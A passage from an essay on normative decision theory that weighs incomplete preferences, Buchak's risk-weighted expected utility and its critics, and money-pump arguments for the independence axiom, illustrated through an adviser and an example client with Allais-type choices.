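Leaving some pairs unranked is defensible. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts about the completeness axiom, which rules this out. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (2021) recounts that Robert Aumann, who developed expected utility theory without the axiom in 1962, called it "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". A client may have no settled view about whether a sure 3,000 is worth a 0.80 or a 0.90 chance of 4,000. If so, a repair that returns one number attributes to the client a more precise preference than the client has.

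The adviser still needs a rule for the pairs left unranked. Dubra and colleagues show that a single utility function can always respect every ranking in the incomplete preference, including the strict ones. Maximising it never leads to an option that the incomplete preference ranks below another available one. But there are usually many such functions, and the one the adviser picks doesn't show which pairs were unranked. If the set runs from 0.75 to 0.94, some of its functions overturn S1 and others overturn R2, so the adviser must again choose between the earlier repairs, although within known limits. Manzini and Mariotti (2004), in *A theory of vague expected utility*, suppose instead that people fill the gaps with rules of thumb. Their theory can explain violations of independence and even cycles, so it describes how clients decide, not what an adviser should recommend.

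The gaps cause another problem when outcomes differ in more than money. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, under mild assumptions, a person with such gaps who satisfies independence must sometimes prefer a lottery to a sure outcome even though they prefer none of the lottery's possible results to that outcome. For example, suppose a client judges jobs by two utility functions and moves only if both favor the move. Compared with staying put, one new job scores +3 and −1, and another scores −1 and +3. The client prefers neither job to staying. But a coin toss between them scores +1 on both functions, so the client should accept the toss, even though either result gives them a job they don't prefer to their current one. This can't happen when the outcomes are sums of money, as they are for the example client, because everyone agrees on how to rank those.

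The repair also needs a lot of data. One reversal is enough to remove a ranking, but no number of successful tests can prove that it survives every mixture. If the client sometimes answers at random, an adviser who asks enough questions will eventually see almost every ranking reversed. The adviser should therefore remove a ranking only after the client has reversed it repeatedly. Under cautious expected utility, the adviser starts with every utility function and rules out any that gives a lottery a lower certainty equivalent than the client does. Until the data are complete, the set of remaining functions is too large, so the repair ranks too few pairs of lotteries rather than too many.

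Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and Marinacci interpret the core as the rankings the person is sure of. This fits a client who hesitates over S1 and R2, or who says that either answer would be acceptable. But some people understand both problems, give the same answers every time, and are as sure of S1 over R1 as they are of R2 over S2. The core leaves out preferences these people firmly hold, and an adviser who treats those pairs as undecided ignores what the client has said.

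## Buchak's case for leaving the preferences as they are

Allais thought that a very prudent person could hold preferences like the example client's and be fully rational. Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) builds a theory of rational choice that permits such preferences. If she is right, the client's S1 and R2 need no repair, and an adviser who overturns either one replaces a reasonable attitude to risk with a different one.

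### A third thing to decide

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, an article drawn largely from the book, Buchak describes two people who would both rather have $50 than toss a coin for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would get as much from the second $50 as from the first, but he prefers a guaranteed $50 to the risk of ending up with nothing. Expected utility theory has to explain both preferences with a utility function that flattens out as the amount of money grows, which describes Alice correctly but not Bob.

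On the usual view, choosing well requires judging how much you value each outcome and how likely each option is to bring it about. Buchak argues that you must also decide how much risk of something worse you will accept for a chance of something better. Two people can value money equally and agree about the odds, yet one takes the long shot and the other takes the safe sum, because they have different strategies for getting what they both want. Expected utility theory allows only the strategy of doing best on average. Buchak thinks this restriction needs an argument, and in the second half of her book she tries to show that the existing arguments fail.

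Many philosophers hold that a utility function only summarizes someone's preferences, so that nothing about Bob's feelings could make it wrong. They have no problem with Bob's single choice, but they do with Allais's pair of choices, because no utility function fits both. Buchak imagines how a man called Maurice might reason about the pair. C and D have the same worst outcome, which is nothing, and nearly equal chances of winning, so he chooses the one with the larger prize. He chooses A over B because A's worst outcome is a million, and B's chance of a bigger prize isn't enough to make up for losing that guarantee. In both cases he compares features of whole lotteries, such as their worst outcomes, which expected utility theory doesn't let him count separately.

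### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak calls her theory risk-weighted expected utility, or REU. Number a lottery's outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, and let Pᵢ be the chance of getting xᵢ or something better. Then

REU(L) = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

Buchak's formula starts with the utility you are sure to get and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting at least that much. The risk function r increases from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility. If r is convex, getting steeper as p rises, the worse outcomes get more weight than their probabilities.

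Arif Ahmed, in a review of *Risk and Rationality*, works through a bet that wins or loses $1 on a coin toss. For someone with r(p) = p² whose utility is proportional to money, the bet is worth −1 + 0.25 × 2, or −$0.50. Reducing the loss by 67 cents would make the bet acceptable, but the win would have to increase by $2 to do the same.

With the risk function r(p) = p², a lottery is worth what you would expect from the worse of two independent plays. This is because the chance that both plays do at least as well as some outcome is the square of the chance that a single play does.

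REU uses the formula for rank-dependent utility, with r in place of the weighting function w. Buchak describes it as a generalisation of Quiggin's theory to cases where the probabilities are the person's own degrees of belief. Unlike prospect theory, it treats gains and losses alike. The larger difference is that economists fit w to people's choices to predict them, whereas REU is a theory of how a person should choose, given their r. Those economists can regard w as a misperception of the odds, but a person with a convex r may know the odds exactly. The function r represents how much the person cares about the worse possibilities.

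Buchak supports the formula with a representation theorem. Anyone whose preferences satisfy her axioms has exactly one probability function, exactly one risk function, and a utility function that is fixed apart from its zero and unit. We could therefore tell Alice from Bob by observing enough of their choices. We would find their utilities by comparing options that rank the possible events in the same order, much as in the tradeoff method, where the weights cancel.

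The axioms also keep part of the sure-thing principle. A shared payment can be ignored if changing it doesn't alter how the events rank from best to worst. Suppose one option pays 3,000 on 25 of a hundred tickets, another pays 4,000 on 20 of them and nothing on the other 5, and both pay 5,000 on the remaining 75. Raising the 5,000 to 10,000 must not change the choice, because those 75 tickets still pay the most under both options. Lowering it to nothing can change the choice, because those tickets then pay the least. A client who switched when the 5,000 became 10,000 would violate REU as well as expected utility.

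### The two classic problems

The conditions for both patterns are those already given for rank-dependent utility. In Allais's problem, m is the utility of 1 million on a scale where nothing has utility 0 and 5 million has utility 1. If r(p) = p², B is worth 0.9801m + 0.01(1 − m), so choosing A requires m to be above about 0.33. Choosing D over C requires 0.01 > 0.0121m, so m must be below about 0.83. Buchak's example uses m = 0.5, but anyone with m between these limits chooses A and D, so the pattern doesn't depend on a finely chosen utility.

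The same risk function can't produce the common-ratio pattern, which requires v to lie between r(0.80) and r(0.20)/r(0.25). For p², both are 0.64. They are equal for every power of p because 0.20/0.25 = 0.80.

Some other convex functions leave a gap between the two numbers. One is r(p) = (e²ᵖ − 1)/(e² − 1), for which r(0.80) is 0.619 and r(0.20)/r(0.25) is 0.758. Bob values every dollar equally, so his v is 0.75, which lies between those two numbers. He could therefore choose S1 and R2 for the reason Buchak gives.

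| Risk function | Values of m that give A and D | Values of v that give S1 and R2 |
|---|---|---|
| p² | 0.33 to 0.83 | None |
| (e²ᵖ − 1)/(e² − 1) | 0.60 to 0.90 | 0.62 to 0.76 |
| 0.8p up to p = 0.94, then a straight line to 1 | 0.66 to 0.91 | 0.64 to 0.80 |

The risk function in the second row does not fit the example client. The client is indifferent between a sure 3,000 and a 94% chance of 4,000, so v must equal r(0.94), which is 0.87 in that row and too high for R2. The function in the last row puts v at 0.75 and reproduces all three recorded choices, as well as the preference for a 42% chance of 4,000 over a 50% chance of 3,000. In effect, this client values money in proportion to the amount and gives about a quarter of the weight to the worst 6% of possibilities.

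The weighting function fitted to the client earlier, with γ = 0.74, also counts as a risk function, since the theory only requires r to increase. But it gives small chances of the best prize more weight than their probability, so it describes someone who is cautious about likely prizes and bold about unlikely ones. Maurice's concern for the minimum explains only the caution. Before telling a client that REU justifies their choices, an adviser should find out whether the client would defend both attitudes.

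### Whether the weighting is a reason or a mistake

Since the formula also describes how people behave, Buchak has to explain why it belongs in a theory of rationality. In *Replies to Commentators* (2017), she points out that people tend to keep the Allais choices after reading the argument against them, but correct cycles in their preferences. The later experiments partly support her claim, since people reliably corrected violations of transitivity but not of independence. However, many of the Osnabrück subjects changed their choices after reading one argument, so their choices were less stable than Maurice's.

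The reasons people give are also mixed. The philosopher James Joyce suggested that the Allais pattern arises because people overvalue losses and because the wording of a problem changes what they count as a loss. A million for certain, for example, starts to feel like something they already own. He and Buchak both consider these tendencies irrational, and Buchak accepts that they could explain some choices. She cites a 2003 experiment by Adam Oliver with health outcomes, in which 14 of 38 people showed the Allais pattern. Of the seven who explained both of their choices, two gave reasons that suggested rank-dependent weighting, two gave reasons that fitted Joyce's explanation, and three mixed them. In MacCrimmon's two experiments from 1968, about 40% of the subjects made the Allais choices, but 80% in one and 50% in the other picked the written argument for those choices as the more logical.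 Some people therefore favored the argument even though they hadn't acted on it, which supports Buchak's view that it is more than an excuse.

Seven people are far too few to estimate how common each reason is, but they do show that two clients can make the same choices for different reasons. On Buchak's view, only one of those clients may be rational, so an adviser has to ask clients why they chose as they did.

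Ahmed's main objection, which doesn't depend on psychology, is that REU permits choices that seem obviously wrong. Suppose you prefer lottery ticket X to lottery ticket Y. One bet gives you X if a coin lands heads, another gives you Y if it lands heads, and both give you the same thing on tails. REU permits you to choose the bet with Y. The example client does something very similar, preferring S1 to R1 but preferring a one-in-four chance of R1 to a one-in-four chance of S1.

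Buchak accepts a weaker principle, which applies only when one option is at least as good in every fully specified state. It doesn't settle the client's case, because R2 pays more on tickets 1 to 20 and S2 pays more on tickets 21 to 25. Ahmed replies that the best reasons for accepting this weaker principle also support the stronger one. His example shows how appealing the stronger principle is, but for known probabilities that principle comes close to restating independence. Someone who rejects independence because a lottery's worth depends on the whole lottery can reply that the coin toss changes the whole lottery.

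Pettigrew raises a different objection, which treats the value of an option as an estimate of how well it will turn out. For example, one bet pays 100 if a coin lands heads and nothing otherwise, another pays 100 if it lands tails and nothing otherwise, and a third option pays 50 for certain. An expected-utility maximiser values all three at 50. A person with r(p) = p² values each bet at 25 and the certain option at 50. Whichever way the coin lands, the squared errors add up to 5,000 for the first person and 6,250 for the second, so the second person's estimates are worse.

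Buchak replies that the value of an option ranks it as a means to the person's ends and isn't an estimate of anything. Someone who cares more about bad outcomes will not agree that an error of 25 matters equally wherever it falls. She grants that this view has a drawback, since a follower of REU can't regard the value of an option as an accurate forecast in the ordinary sense. The argument also doesn't show that the person will choose badly. Here they take the sure 50, which neither bet beats in every case. Redescribing the outcomes so that expected utility theory covers these preferences would lead to the same advice. Whether such a person loses out over a series of bets or choices is a separate question.

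### When a sure million is a gamble

The most damaging objection uses REU's own formula. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, point out that people want a million for the life it leads to, which could still go well or badly. Expected utility theory gives the same answer whether we describe the million as one outcome or as thousands of possible lives with the same average utility. REU can give different answers, because it depends on how spread out the outcomes are, and grouping them changes the spread.

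Thoma and Weisberg give the example of a gamble with equal chances of utilities 0, 1 and 2. With r(p) = p², the gamble is worth 4/9 + 1/9, or 5/9. On its own, an even chance of 0 or 1 is worth 1/4. If we replace the two lower outcomes with a single outcome worth 1/4, the gamble's value falls to 4/9. Buchak therefore holds that REU applies only to final outcomes, whose value doesn't depend on anything else that might happen. Savage called a problem described in this way a grand-world problem, as opposed to the simplified small-world problems that people usually solve.

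Thoma and Weisberg turn Allais's problem into a grand-world one by replacing each sum with a bell curve of possible lives. The curves for nothing, 1 million and 5 million are centred on utilities of 0, 1 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.2. Thoma and Weisberg keep r(p) = p².

| Option | Value with fixed outcomes | Value with uncertain lives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.887 |
| B | 0.990 | 0.900 |
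| C | 0.012 | −0.079 |
| D | 0.020 | −0.073 |

B now beats A, and D still beats C, so the Allais pattern disappears. The reason is easier to see if REU is thought of as the worse of two plays. Under A, both plays bring the same prize, so the background risk has its full effect in pulling the worse life below the average. Under B, the plays bring different prizes about a fifth of the time. The curves for those two prizes barely overlap, so the worse life is almost always the one with the smaller prize, and the background risk doesn't pull it below that prize's average. Uncertainty about the rest of life therefore lowers the value of A more than that of B.

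Changing the risk function doesn't help much. Thoma and Weisberg found no power of p that restores the pattern when the standard deviation is 0.2. At 0.19, the power has to be between 2.5 and 2.6, and at 0.1 it can be from 2.05 to almost 2.9. But a standard deviation of 0.1 means you think there is less than one chance in 10²² that life with the million won't be better than the life you now expect. Even p² is very cautious. A person with that function and utility proportional to money would refuse a coin toss between losing $100 and winning $299. Thoma and Weisberg tried only bell curves and powers of p, so a better model might exist, but they think it is up to REU's supporters to find one.

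One of Buchak's two answers in 2017 was to change the model. She reduced the utility of 5 million from 2 to 1.3, since most people would value the extra 4 million less than the first million. She also replaced the bell curves with lopsided ones. A million probably brings a very good life, with a small chance of a poor one, and no windfall probably brings an ordinary life, with a small chance of a wonderful one. With these changes, r(p) = p² gives the Allais pattern even when the spread is 0.17. The lives also overlap somewhat, since in the model a million has a 0.3% chance of bringing a utility below 0.5.

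Her critics answered in 2019 that 0.17 is the scale parameter of the lopsided curve, not its standard deviation. The standard deviation is only 0.106, close to the value Buchak had agreed was implausibly small. On her model, the chance that life with the million turns out no better than the life you would expect without it is about one in three million. That is higher than the earlier figure but still much too small for anyone who might fall ill or lose the money. The critics also saw no reason for the curve to be lopsided, because a million makes very good lives more likely as well as very bad ones less likely.

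Buchak's other answer was that people take the problem at face value. In a thought experiment we are supposed to ignore complications, just as we aren't supposed to stop the trolley by some method outside the puzzle. People who choose A talk about getting the million for certain, not about what might happen to it afterwards, and the Allais pattern also appears with outcomes such as health. If the sums stand for things that are valuable in themselves, Maurice's reasoning is sound and REU captures it. But if people should really be thinking about whole lives, they are misapplying good reasoning, and it is correct that REU doesn't support their choice.

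This second answer preserves the theory but gives up much of its practical use. As her critics replied, nobody ever faces a choice without background risk, since even a holiday won in a prize draw becomes part of a life that could go wrong tomorrow. Under REU, the ordinary person's answer to an idealised question would then be rational, but choosing that way in real life would be irrational. The critics also asked why we should trust an intuition about an imaginary case when it misleads us in nearly every real one.

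The example client has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the client's utility is proportional to money and r(p) = p². Alone, S1 is worth 0.75 and R1 is worth 0.64, so the client takes the sure 3,000. But if the client's other income and expenses are also uncertain, following a bell curve independent of the lottery, R1 has the higher value once the curve's standard deviation exceeds roughly 3,400. Most people's finances over a few years are more uncertain than that. Combining many similar choices has the same effect. A hundred plays of R1, taken together, are worth about 311,000 to the client, compared with 300,000 for a hundred sure payments. So an adviser who applies REU to the client's whole financial position will often recommend the option with the higher average, as expected utility with a nearly linear utility function would. The defence of S1 is strongest when the payment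 is large compared with everything else that is uncertain, or when the client has good reason to treat it separately.

### Losing the simple calculations

The same feature of REU makes ordinary decisions harder to work out. Briggs argues in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* that followers of REU lose an important way to simplify their choices. The paper's example is whether to buy a frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may come with a free topping, which may contain an unwelcome additive. An expected-utility maximiser can average the utilities of the cursed cases and the rest separately, then combine the two averages. Under REU, what the cursed cases contribute may depend on what happens in the others.

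Buchak replied that some groupings work. A group of outcomes that are next to each other in the ranking has a fixed equivalent as long as its probability and its place in the ranking stay the same. In Thoma and Weisberg's gamble over 0, 1 and 2, the correct replacement for the two lower outcomes is 3/8, not the 1/4 they are worth alone, and it remains 3/8 if the best outcome improves from 2 to 3. Grouping by curse works because the cursed cases are all worse than the uncursed ones. Grouping by topping doesn't, because the cases with a topping are spread through the ranking. Buchak suggests that this is sensible, since a buyer ought to think about the curse first.

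The reply helps, but someone can use 3/8 only if they know that there is a one-in-three chance of something better. An adviser who knows only one part of a client's affairs often won't know that. Briggs's review of *Risk and Rationality* (2015) suggests a compromise that Buchak doesn't endorse: there are several levels of ideal rationality, and expected utility and REU are each useful in different circumstances.

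### One attitude for all stakes

Buchak also argues for REU from a theorem that the economist Matthew Rabin published in 2000. Suppose an expected-utility maximiser would refuse a coin toss between losing $100 and winning $110 at any level of wealth. An extra dollar must then be worth at least 9% less to them at the top of each $210 range of wealth than at the bottom. Over $21,000 the decline compounds a hundred times, which leaves an extra dollar worth less than a ten-thousandth of its original value. This person would refuse to risk $1,000 on a coin toss, however large the prize. Few people are that cautious, so a curved utility function can't explain why people refuse small bets.

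REU can explain refusing the small bet without any curvature in the utility function. Someone whose utility is proportional to money refuses it if r(0.5) is below 100/210, or about 0.476. With r(0.5) at 0.45, they would still risk $1,000 for a prize above about $1,220. But this explanation also weakens once we include background risk.

In *On Risk and Rationality*, Armendt doubts that the theorem does so much harm to expected utility as a theory of one person's choices at one time. The theorem applies only if the person would refuse the bet at every level of wealth, or at least over a wide range. Armendt might refuse it now but judges that he would accept it if he had $100,000 more, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to his preferences. The objection weakens one argument for REU but doesn't affect the client's case, because S1 and R2 conflict whatever the client would do if richer.

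Armendt mainly asks why a rational person should have a single risk function. Suppose one gamble is between gaining and losing 10 units of utility, and another is between gaining and losing a billion, where the loss is something like slow death by torture. If the probabilities are the same, REU requires the person to weight them in the same way. Being more cautious about the second gamble seems reasonable, and the shape of the utility function can't account for that caution, because the payoffs are already in units of utility. Armendt compares REU to a law that lets drivers depart from the speed limit however they like, provided they do so in the same way on every road. Buchak suggests in her book that if people used different risk functions for different kinds of gamble, it would be hard to see how they could compare gambles of different kinds. Armendt doesn't think this is enough to show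 that a rational person should have a single function.

He also asks about gains and losses. Many people take $490 over an even chance of $1,000, but prefer an even chance of losing $1,000 to a certain loss of $490. If utility is nearly linear over these sums, the first choice requires r(0.5) to be below 0.49 and the second, above 0.51. Buchak can call one of the choices a mistake. But a strategy has a starting point, as Armendt notes, so someone who may rationally care about the shape of a gamble might also rationally care about where they started.

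Bottomley and Williamson (2023), in *Rational risk-aversion*, agree with Buchak that expected utility theory prohibits reasonable preferences, but they reject her replacement. REU violates betweenness, the principle that if two lotteries are equally good, a random choice between them should be just as good. With r(p) = p², a sure utility of 0.25 and an even chance of 1 or 0 are both worth 0.25, but tossing a coin to decide between them is worth only 0.19. The person would pay to avoid the toss, even though they don't mind which lottery they get. Bottomley and Williamson also share Armendt's worry about small and large stakes.

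They defend weighted-linear utility instead, in which each outcome has a weight, g, as well as a utility:

V(L) = [p₁g(x₁)u(x₁) + … + pₙg(xₙ)u(xₙ)] / [p₁g(x₁) + … + pₙg(xₙ)]

The weight depends on the outcome, not its rank, so caution can vary with the stakes. If getting nothing has five times the weight of winning either 3,000 or 4,000, the formula gives the client a v of about 0.76 and reproduces S1, R2 and the other recorded answers. Two theories of rational caution therefore fit the client's answers equally well. They disagree about mixtures, so an adviser could find two lotteries that the client considers equally good and ask whether a coin toss between them would be any worse.

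The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2022 survey lists aversion to risk among four major challenges to the claim that expected utility theory describes all rational preferences. Philosophers have not agreed on a replacement. Even if we accept the client's choices, it remains open how to extend them to new ones, as Buchak's disagreement with Bottomley and Williamson shows.

### Choosing for someone else

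An adviser who accepts REU still has to measure the client's utilities and weights, and can use the same questions as an adviser who wants to remove the weights. But this adviser then keeps the weights and, with them, all of the client's choices. The adviser can check the result by raising a shared prize that is already the best one, or by asking similar questions about much larger sums. If the client's answers change in the first test, or if no single risk function fits both sets of sums, REU is the wrong model of what this client wants.

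Buchak proposes that an adviser who doesn't know the person's attitude to risk should choose as if they had the most cautious attitude within reason, and use their actual attitude once it is known. She thinks taking a risk on someone's behalf requires a justification they could accept, and a cautious person could reasonably object to a gamble they would never have taken. Expected utility theorists would dispute this default, since caution costs people money on average. It is also unclear which attitudes are within reason, as the argument over p² shows.

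A cautious default can also misrepresent a particular person. With r(p) = p² and utility proportional to money, scaled so that 4,000 has utility 1, a 50% chance of 3,000 is worth 0.188 and a 42% chance of 4,000 is worth 0.176. The adviser would therefore choose the 50% chance of 3,000. The example client, who is very cautious about giving up a sure thing, would rather have the 42% chance of 4,000. On Buchak's rule, the adviser should switch as soon as the client expresses that preference.

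## Whether choosing in stages penalises the violator

Buchak's defence of S1 and R2 treats each as a single choice. Many real decisions come in stages, with some of the uncertainty settled before the last choice. A person who violates independence may then plan one thing and want another when the time comes. Critics argue that this change of mind can cost the person money, and that the loss shows the preferences are irrational, even if each choice looks sensible by itself.

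### A plan and a change of mind

Suppose the client draws one of a hundred numbered tickets in a two-stage game. Tickets 26 to 100 pay nothing and end the game immediately. If the client draws any of tickets 1 to 25, they learn only that the game continues, and choose between a sure 3,000 and a gamble that pays 4,000 on tickets 1 to 20.

At the start, planning to take the 3,000 gives a 25% chance of 3,000 (S2), and planning to gamble gives a 20% chance of 4,000 (R2). The client prefers R2, so they plan to gamble. If the game continues, however, the choice is between S1 and R1, and the client prefers S1, the sure 3,000.

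A person who carries out their own plans is dynamically consistent. The client's preference between the two plans reverses when the 75 losing tickets are removed. An expected-utility maximiser would still carry out their original plan, because removing the tickets multiplies the expected utility of both plans by four and leaves their order unchanged.

### What people plan before the first stage

Kahneman and Tversky put this game to 141 people in 1979. Participants had to choose before the first stage, so they were in effect choosing between S2 and R2. Of these people, 78% chose the sure 3,000, close to the 80% who chose S1 in the ordinary problem and far above the 35% who chose S2 when it appeared as a plain lottery. Kahneman and Tversky called this tendency to disregard the part that the options share the isolation effect.

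Most of these people planned what they would probably want later, so the game would not penalise them. If the same people would pick R2 from a plain list, their choice depends on how the same chances are described. They then violate the assumption that a two-stage lottery is as good as its one-stage equivalent, and they have no single preference between S2 and R2 for a learner to discover. An adviser who asks the question in only one form will record an answer that the other form might reverse.

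People may ignore the first stage to save effort, without judging it irrelevant, so their two-stage answer may not be the considered one and does not by itself justify overturning R2. Most such mismatches disappeared when Benjamin and colleagues let students reconsider both forms together, so the adviser can show the client both forms and ask which answer to keep. The 1979 experiment also did not test whether people stick to their plans, since nobody chose after surviving the first stage.

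### How the change of mind costs money

A client who really plans to gamble is easier to exploit. Suppose the client starts with S2, and any fees come out of winnings. Before the draw, a trader offers R2 in exchange for S2 and a fee of 50. If the game continues, the trader offers the sure 3,000 in exchange for the gamble and another 500. A client who accepts both offers gets 2,450 on tickets 1 to 25, instead of the 3,000 they would have got by refusing both.

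This is a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) requires that the victim pay for something they could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance what offers were coming. A client who looks ahead can escape this pump by refusing the first offer, so Gustafsson uses a different set-up against violations of independence that works on people who look ahead.

This time the client starts with R2. If the game continues, the trader will offer to exchange the gamble for the sure 3,000 at no charge. Before the draw, the trader also offers a contract that cancels the later offer for a fee of 50. The client foresees taking the 3,000, so refusing the contract amounts to choosing S2. The client prefers R2 less 50 to S2 and so pays the fee, though the client could have kept R2 for free by refusing both offers.

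The table shows where each way of handling the two set-ups leads.

| What the client does about the change of mind | Starts with S2, two paid exchanges | Starts with R2, contract on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it (naive choice) | 2,450 on tickets 1–25 | 3,000 on tickets 1–25 |
| Foresees it (sophisticated choice) | 3,000 on tickets 1–25 | 3,950 on tickets 1–20 |
| Sticks to the plan (resolute choice) | 3,950 on tickets 1–20 | 4,000 on tickets 1–20 |

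The resolute client also pays 50 in the first set-up, but gets R2 for it, which is a fair exchange by the client's own standards. The drawback comes later, when the client has to turn down a sure 3,000. The naive client pays no fee in the second set-up, but ends up with S2 after planning on R2.

How much a trader can charge depends on how strong the client's preferences are. Under the weighting formula fitted to the client earlier (γ = 0.74), the client would give up at most about 57 of the 4,000 prize for R2 instead of S2. After the draw, the client would give up to about 930 of the sure 3,000 to avoid the gamble. If the client instead values money in proportion to the amount and gives extra weight to the worst 6% of possibilities, these limits are 250 and 440. In both cases, ignoring the change of mind is the more expensive mistake.

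Gustafsson has another pump for Allais's own problem. A coin toss decides whether a person holds C (heads) or B (tails). After the toss, someone with the Allais pattern will pay to exchange C for D, or B for A. Before the toss, the original arrangement gives a 5% chance of 5 million, a 50% chance of 1 million and a 45% chance of nothing. The exchanges don't change those chances, so the person pays a fee for no benefit. Someone who foresees the offers would still pay a smaller fee at the start to prevent them. The pump also works on the example client if a wheel gives S2 80% of the time and R1 otherwise. With or without the exchanges, the overall chances are 20% for 3,000 and 16% for 4,000.

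### What the argument assumes

The economist Peter Hammond gave the general argument in 1988, showing that independence follows from dynamic consistency together with consequentialism. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* describes consequentialism as evaluating an act "solely based on the possible consequences" that it may induce, which is unrelated to the ethical doctrine of the same name. For a choice in the middle of a tree, this means that only what can still happen matters.

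In the client's game, consequentialism requires the client to choose after the draw as if there had never been a first stage, so the client takes the 3,000. Dynamic consistency requires the client to plan that same choice. Planning to take the 3,000 amounts to choosing S2, so the client must prefer S2 to R2. The same reasoning applies to any pair of lotteries and any mixture. It relies on treating the staged plan and the plain lottery as equivalent, which many of Kahneman and Tversky's subjects apparently did not do.

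Gustafsson's pump doesn't assume that people keep their plans. It needs these assumptions:

- Separability: what it is rational to choose at any point depends only on what can still be reached from there.
- Backward induction: the client predicts their own later choices and takes them into account, at least at points they can reach without having chosen irrationally.
- Continuity of preference: anyone who prefers one lottery to another would still prefer it after some small cost.
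- Unexploitability: a rational person who knows the whole set-up does not pay for what they could have kept by refusing every offer.
- Possibility: someone could actually face this series of offers.
- Invulnerability: if preferences would force an otherwise rational person into such a loss in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational, even if the situation never arises.

The argument requires only modest prediction, because the client makes no more decisions after buying the contract. The client never has to trust their own judgement after a mistake. The argument also does not require preferences to be complete or transitive.

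In return, it establishes only a weak form of independence: if you prefer one lottery to another, you must not have the opposite preference after mixing both with a third. This rules out the combination of S1 and R2, but it isn't enough to derive expected utility theory. Gustafsson points out in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* that the versions of independence differ both in how much they support the theory and in what their defence requires. To defend the version in the usual axioms, *Money-Pump Arguments* also assumes completeness, transitivity and a dominance principle. A client who has no settled preference between S2 and R2 therefore escapes this pump, although Gustafsson has a separate argument against such gaps in preference.

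### Whether the missed tickets still matter

People who defend violating independence most often reject separability. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) argued that a risk can still matter after it has passed. A person who has borne a risk has in a sense consumed it, and what people have consumed can affect what they want next.

Machina's example is a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than give it to either. Her daughter wins the toss. Her son points out that she still prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to his sister, and asks for another toss. She can reasonably refuse, because he has had his chance. The example client, having accepted a 75% risk of nothing, might likewise still see the gamble as part of R2. They would then take it, and the trader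 would have no change of mind to exploit.

The mother's answer is convincing because fairness makes the first toss matter even after it is over. It is harder to see why 75 tickets that the client didn't draw should still matter. Two clients with equal wealth, offered the same choice between 3,000 and a gamble, would have to choose differently because one had just survived a draw. An adviser would need to know which past risks count and how far back to go. Everyone has survived some risks before first meeting an adviser, and if all of those count, they also bear on the original choice between S1 and R1.

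Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute person picks the best plan for the whole decision tree and carries it out, even if they would choose differently if they faced the last decision by itself. Judged by their initial preferences, they do better than someone who foresees a change of mind and plans around it.

Gustafsson replies that the idea loses its appeal once someone explains how it works. If the client still wants the 3,000 after the draw, taking the gamble means acting against their own preference, and the plan no longer serves their ends. If adopting the plan makes them want the gamble, they have escaped the pump by changing their preferences, which does little to defend the old ones. They might instead care about keeping to the plan for its own sake. Gustafsson compares this to caring about a sunk cost, but admits that ruling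 it out goes beyond a purely formal theory of rationality.

Machina's client avoids the first two objections because, on that view, they wanted the gamble both before and after the draw. The remaining dispute is whether it is rational to care about something that can no longer happen. Broome's test for redescribing outcomes required a similar judgement about regret. The money pump can't settle the dispute, because it works only on someone who has already stopped caring about the missed tickets.

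### Buchak's replies to Briggs and Joyce

Briggs argued in 2015 that followers of REU can end up with a dominated strategy, meaning one that does worse in every case than another they could have followed. The client who buys the contract is an example if fees are due whatever happens. Buchak replied that followers of REU are still rational. One defence of the client is that the better strategy was never available, since someone who will take the 3,000 can't secure R2 just by refusing the contract. Gustafsson grants that paying may be the best choice for a person with those preferences, but he faults the preferences for putting the better strategy out of reach.

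Joyce's objection concerns Dutch books, sets of bets that lead a person who prices them separately to accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain. His example is Jacob, who values money in proportion to the amount and has the risk function r(p) = p². One bookmaker offers to sell Jacob, for 10 cents, a bet that pays $1 if an event with a 30% chance occurs. A second offers to buy the same bet from him for 50 cents. Considering each offer separately, Jacob would pay at most 9 cents for the bet and wouldn't sell it for less than 51, so he refuses both and misses a certain profit of 40 cents.

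Buchak agrees that missing the profit would be irrational, but denies that REU recommends it. Jacob should consider the offers together, and taking both is the best of his four possible plans. If he doesn't know the second offer is coming, he may refuse the first. She sees nothing irrational in that, because he never knowingly turns down a way to get free money.

This answers Joyce, but it doesn't help the example client. Once Jacob holds the first bet, the second offer removes his risk, and he would accept it at any price above 9 cents, so he has no reason to abandon the plan halfway. The client does have a reason, and so needs either Machina's view of past risks or McClennen's resolve in addition to planning ahead.

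### The 2026 forum debate

*On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that satisfying independence is sufficient but not necessary for avoiding exploitation. Hammond derived the axiom from two conditions, one of which is consequentialism, and a person who gives up that condition can violate independence and still stick to their plans. The post originally claimed that sophisticated choosers also avoid exploitation. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that they can still pay for something they could have kept for free, and the post's author conceded this in a note.

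Thornley also raised Gustafsson's objections to resolute choice. The author's reply drew on ergodicity economics, which evaluates gambles by the long-run growth of a person's wealth. The author argued that someone who always wants the highest growth rate has no change of mind to resist. Several commenters doubted that such a person violates independence at all. When gains and losses multiply wealth, ergodicity economics recommends the same choices as maximising expected logarithmic utility, and following a plan that you would choose again at every stage takes no special resolve. The author answered that the two approaches differ when gains are added to wealth instead of multiplying it.

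Even if the author is right about that, long-run growth is a poor defence of the example client, because logarithmic utility, like other utility functions, can't produce S1 with R2 at a fixed level of wealth. Still, someone who reliably carries out the best plan is safe from these pumps without satisfying independence. But one commenter noted that resolute choice needs a special moment at which the person fixes the strategy. A person's life, or an adviser's dealings with a client, may not have the obvious starting point that toy problems have.

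### Who has reason to repair

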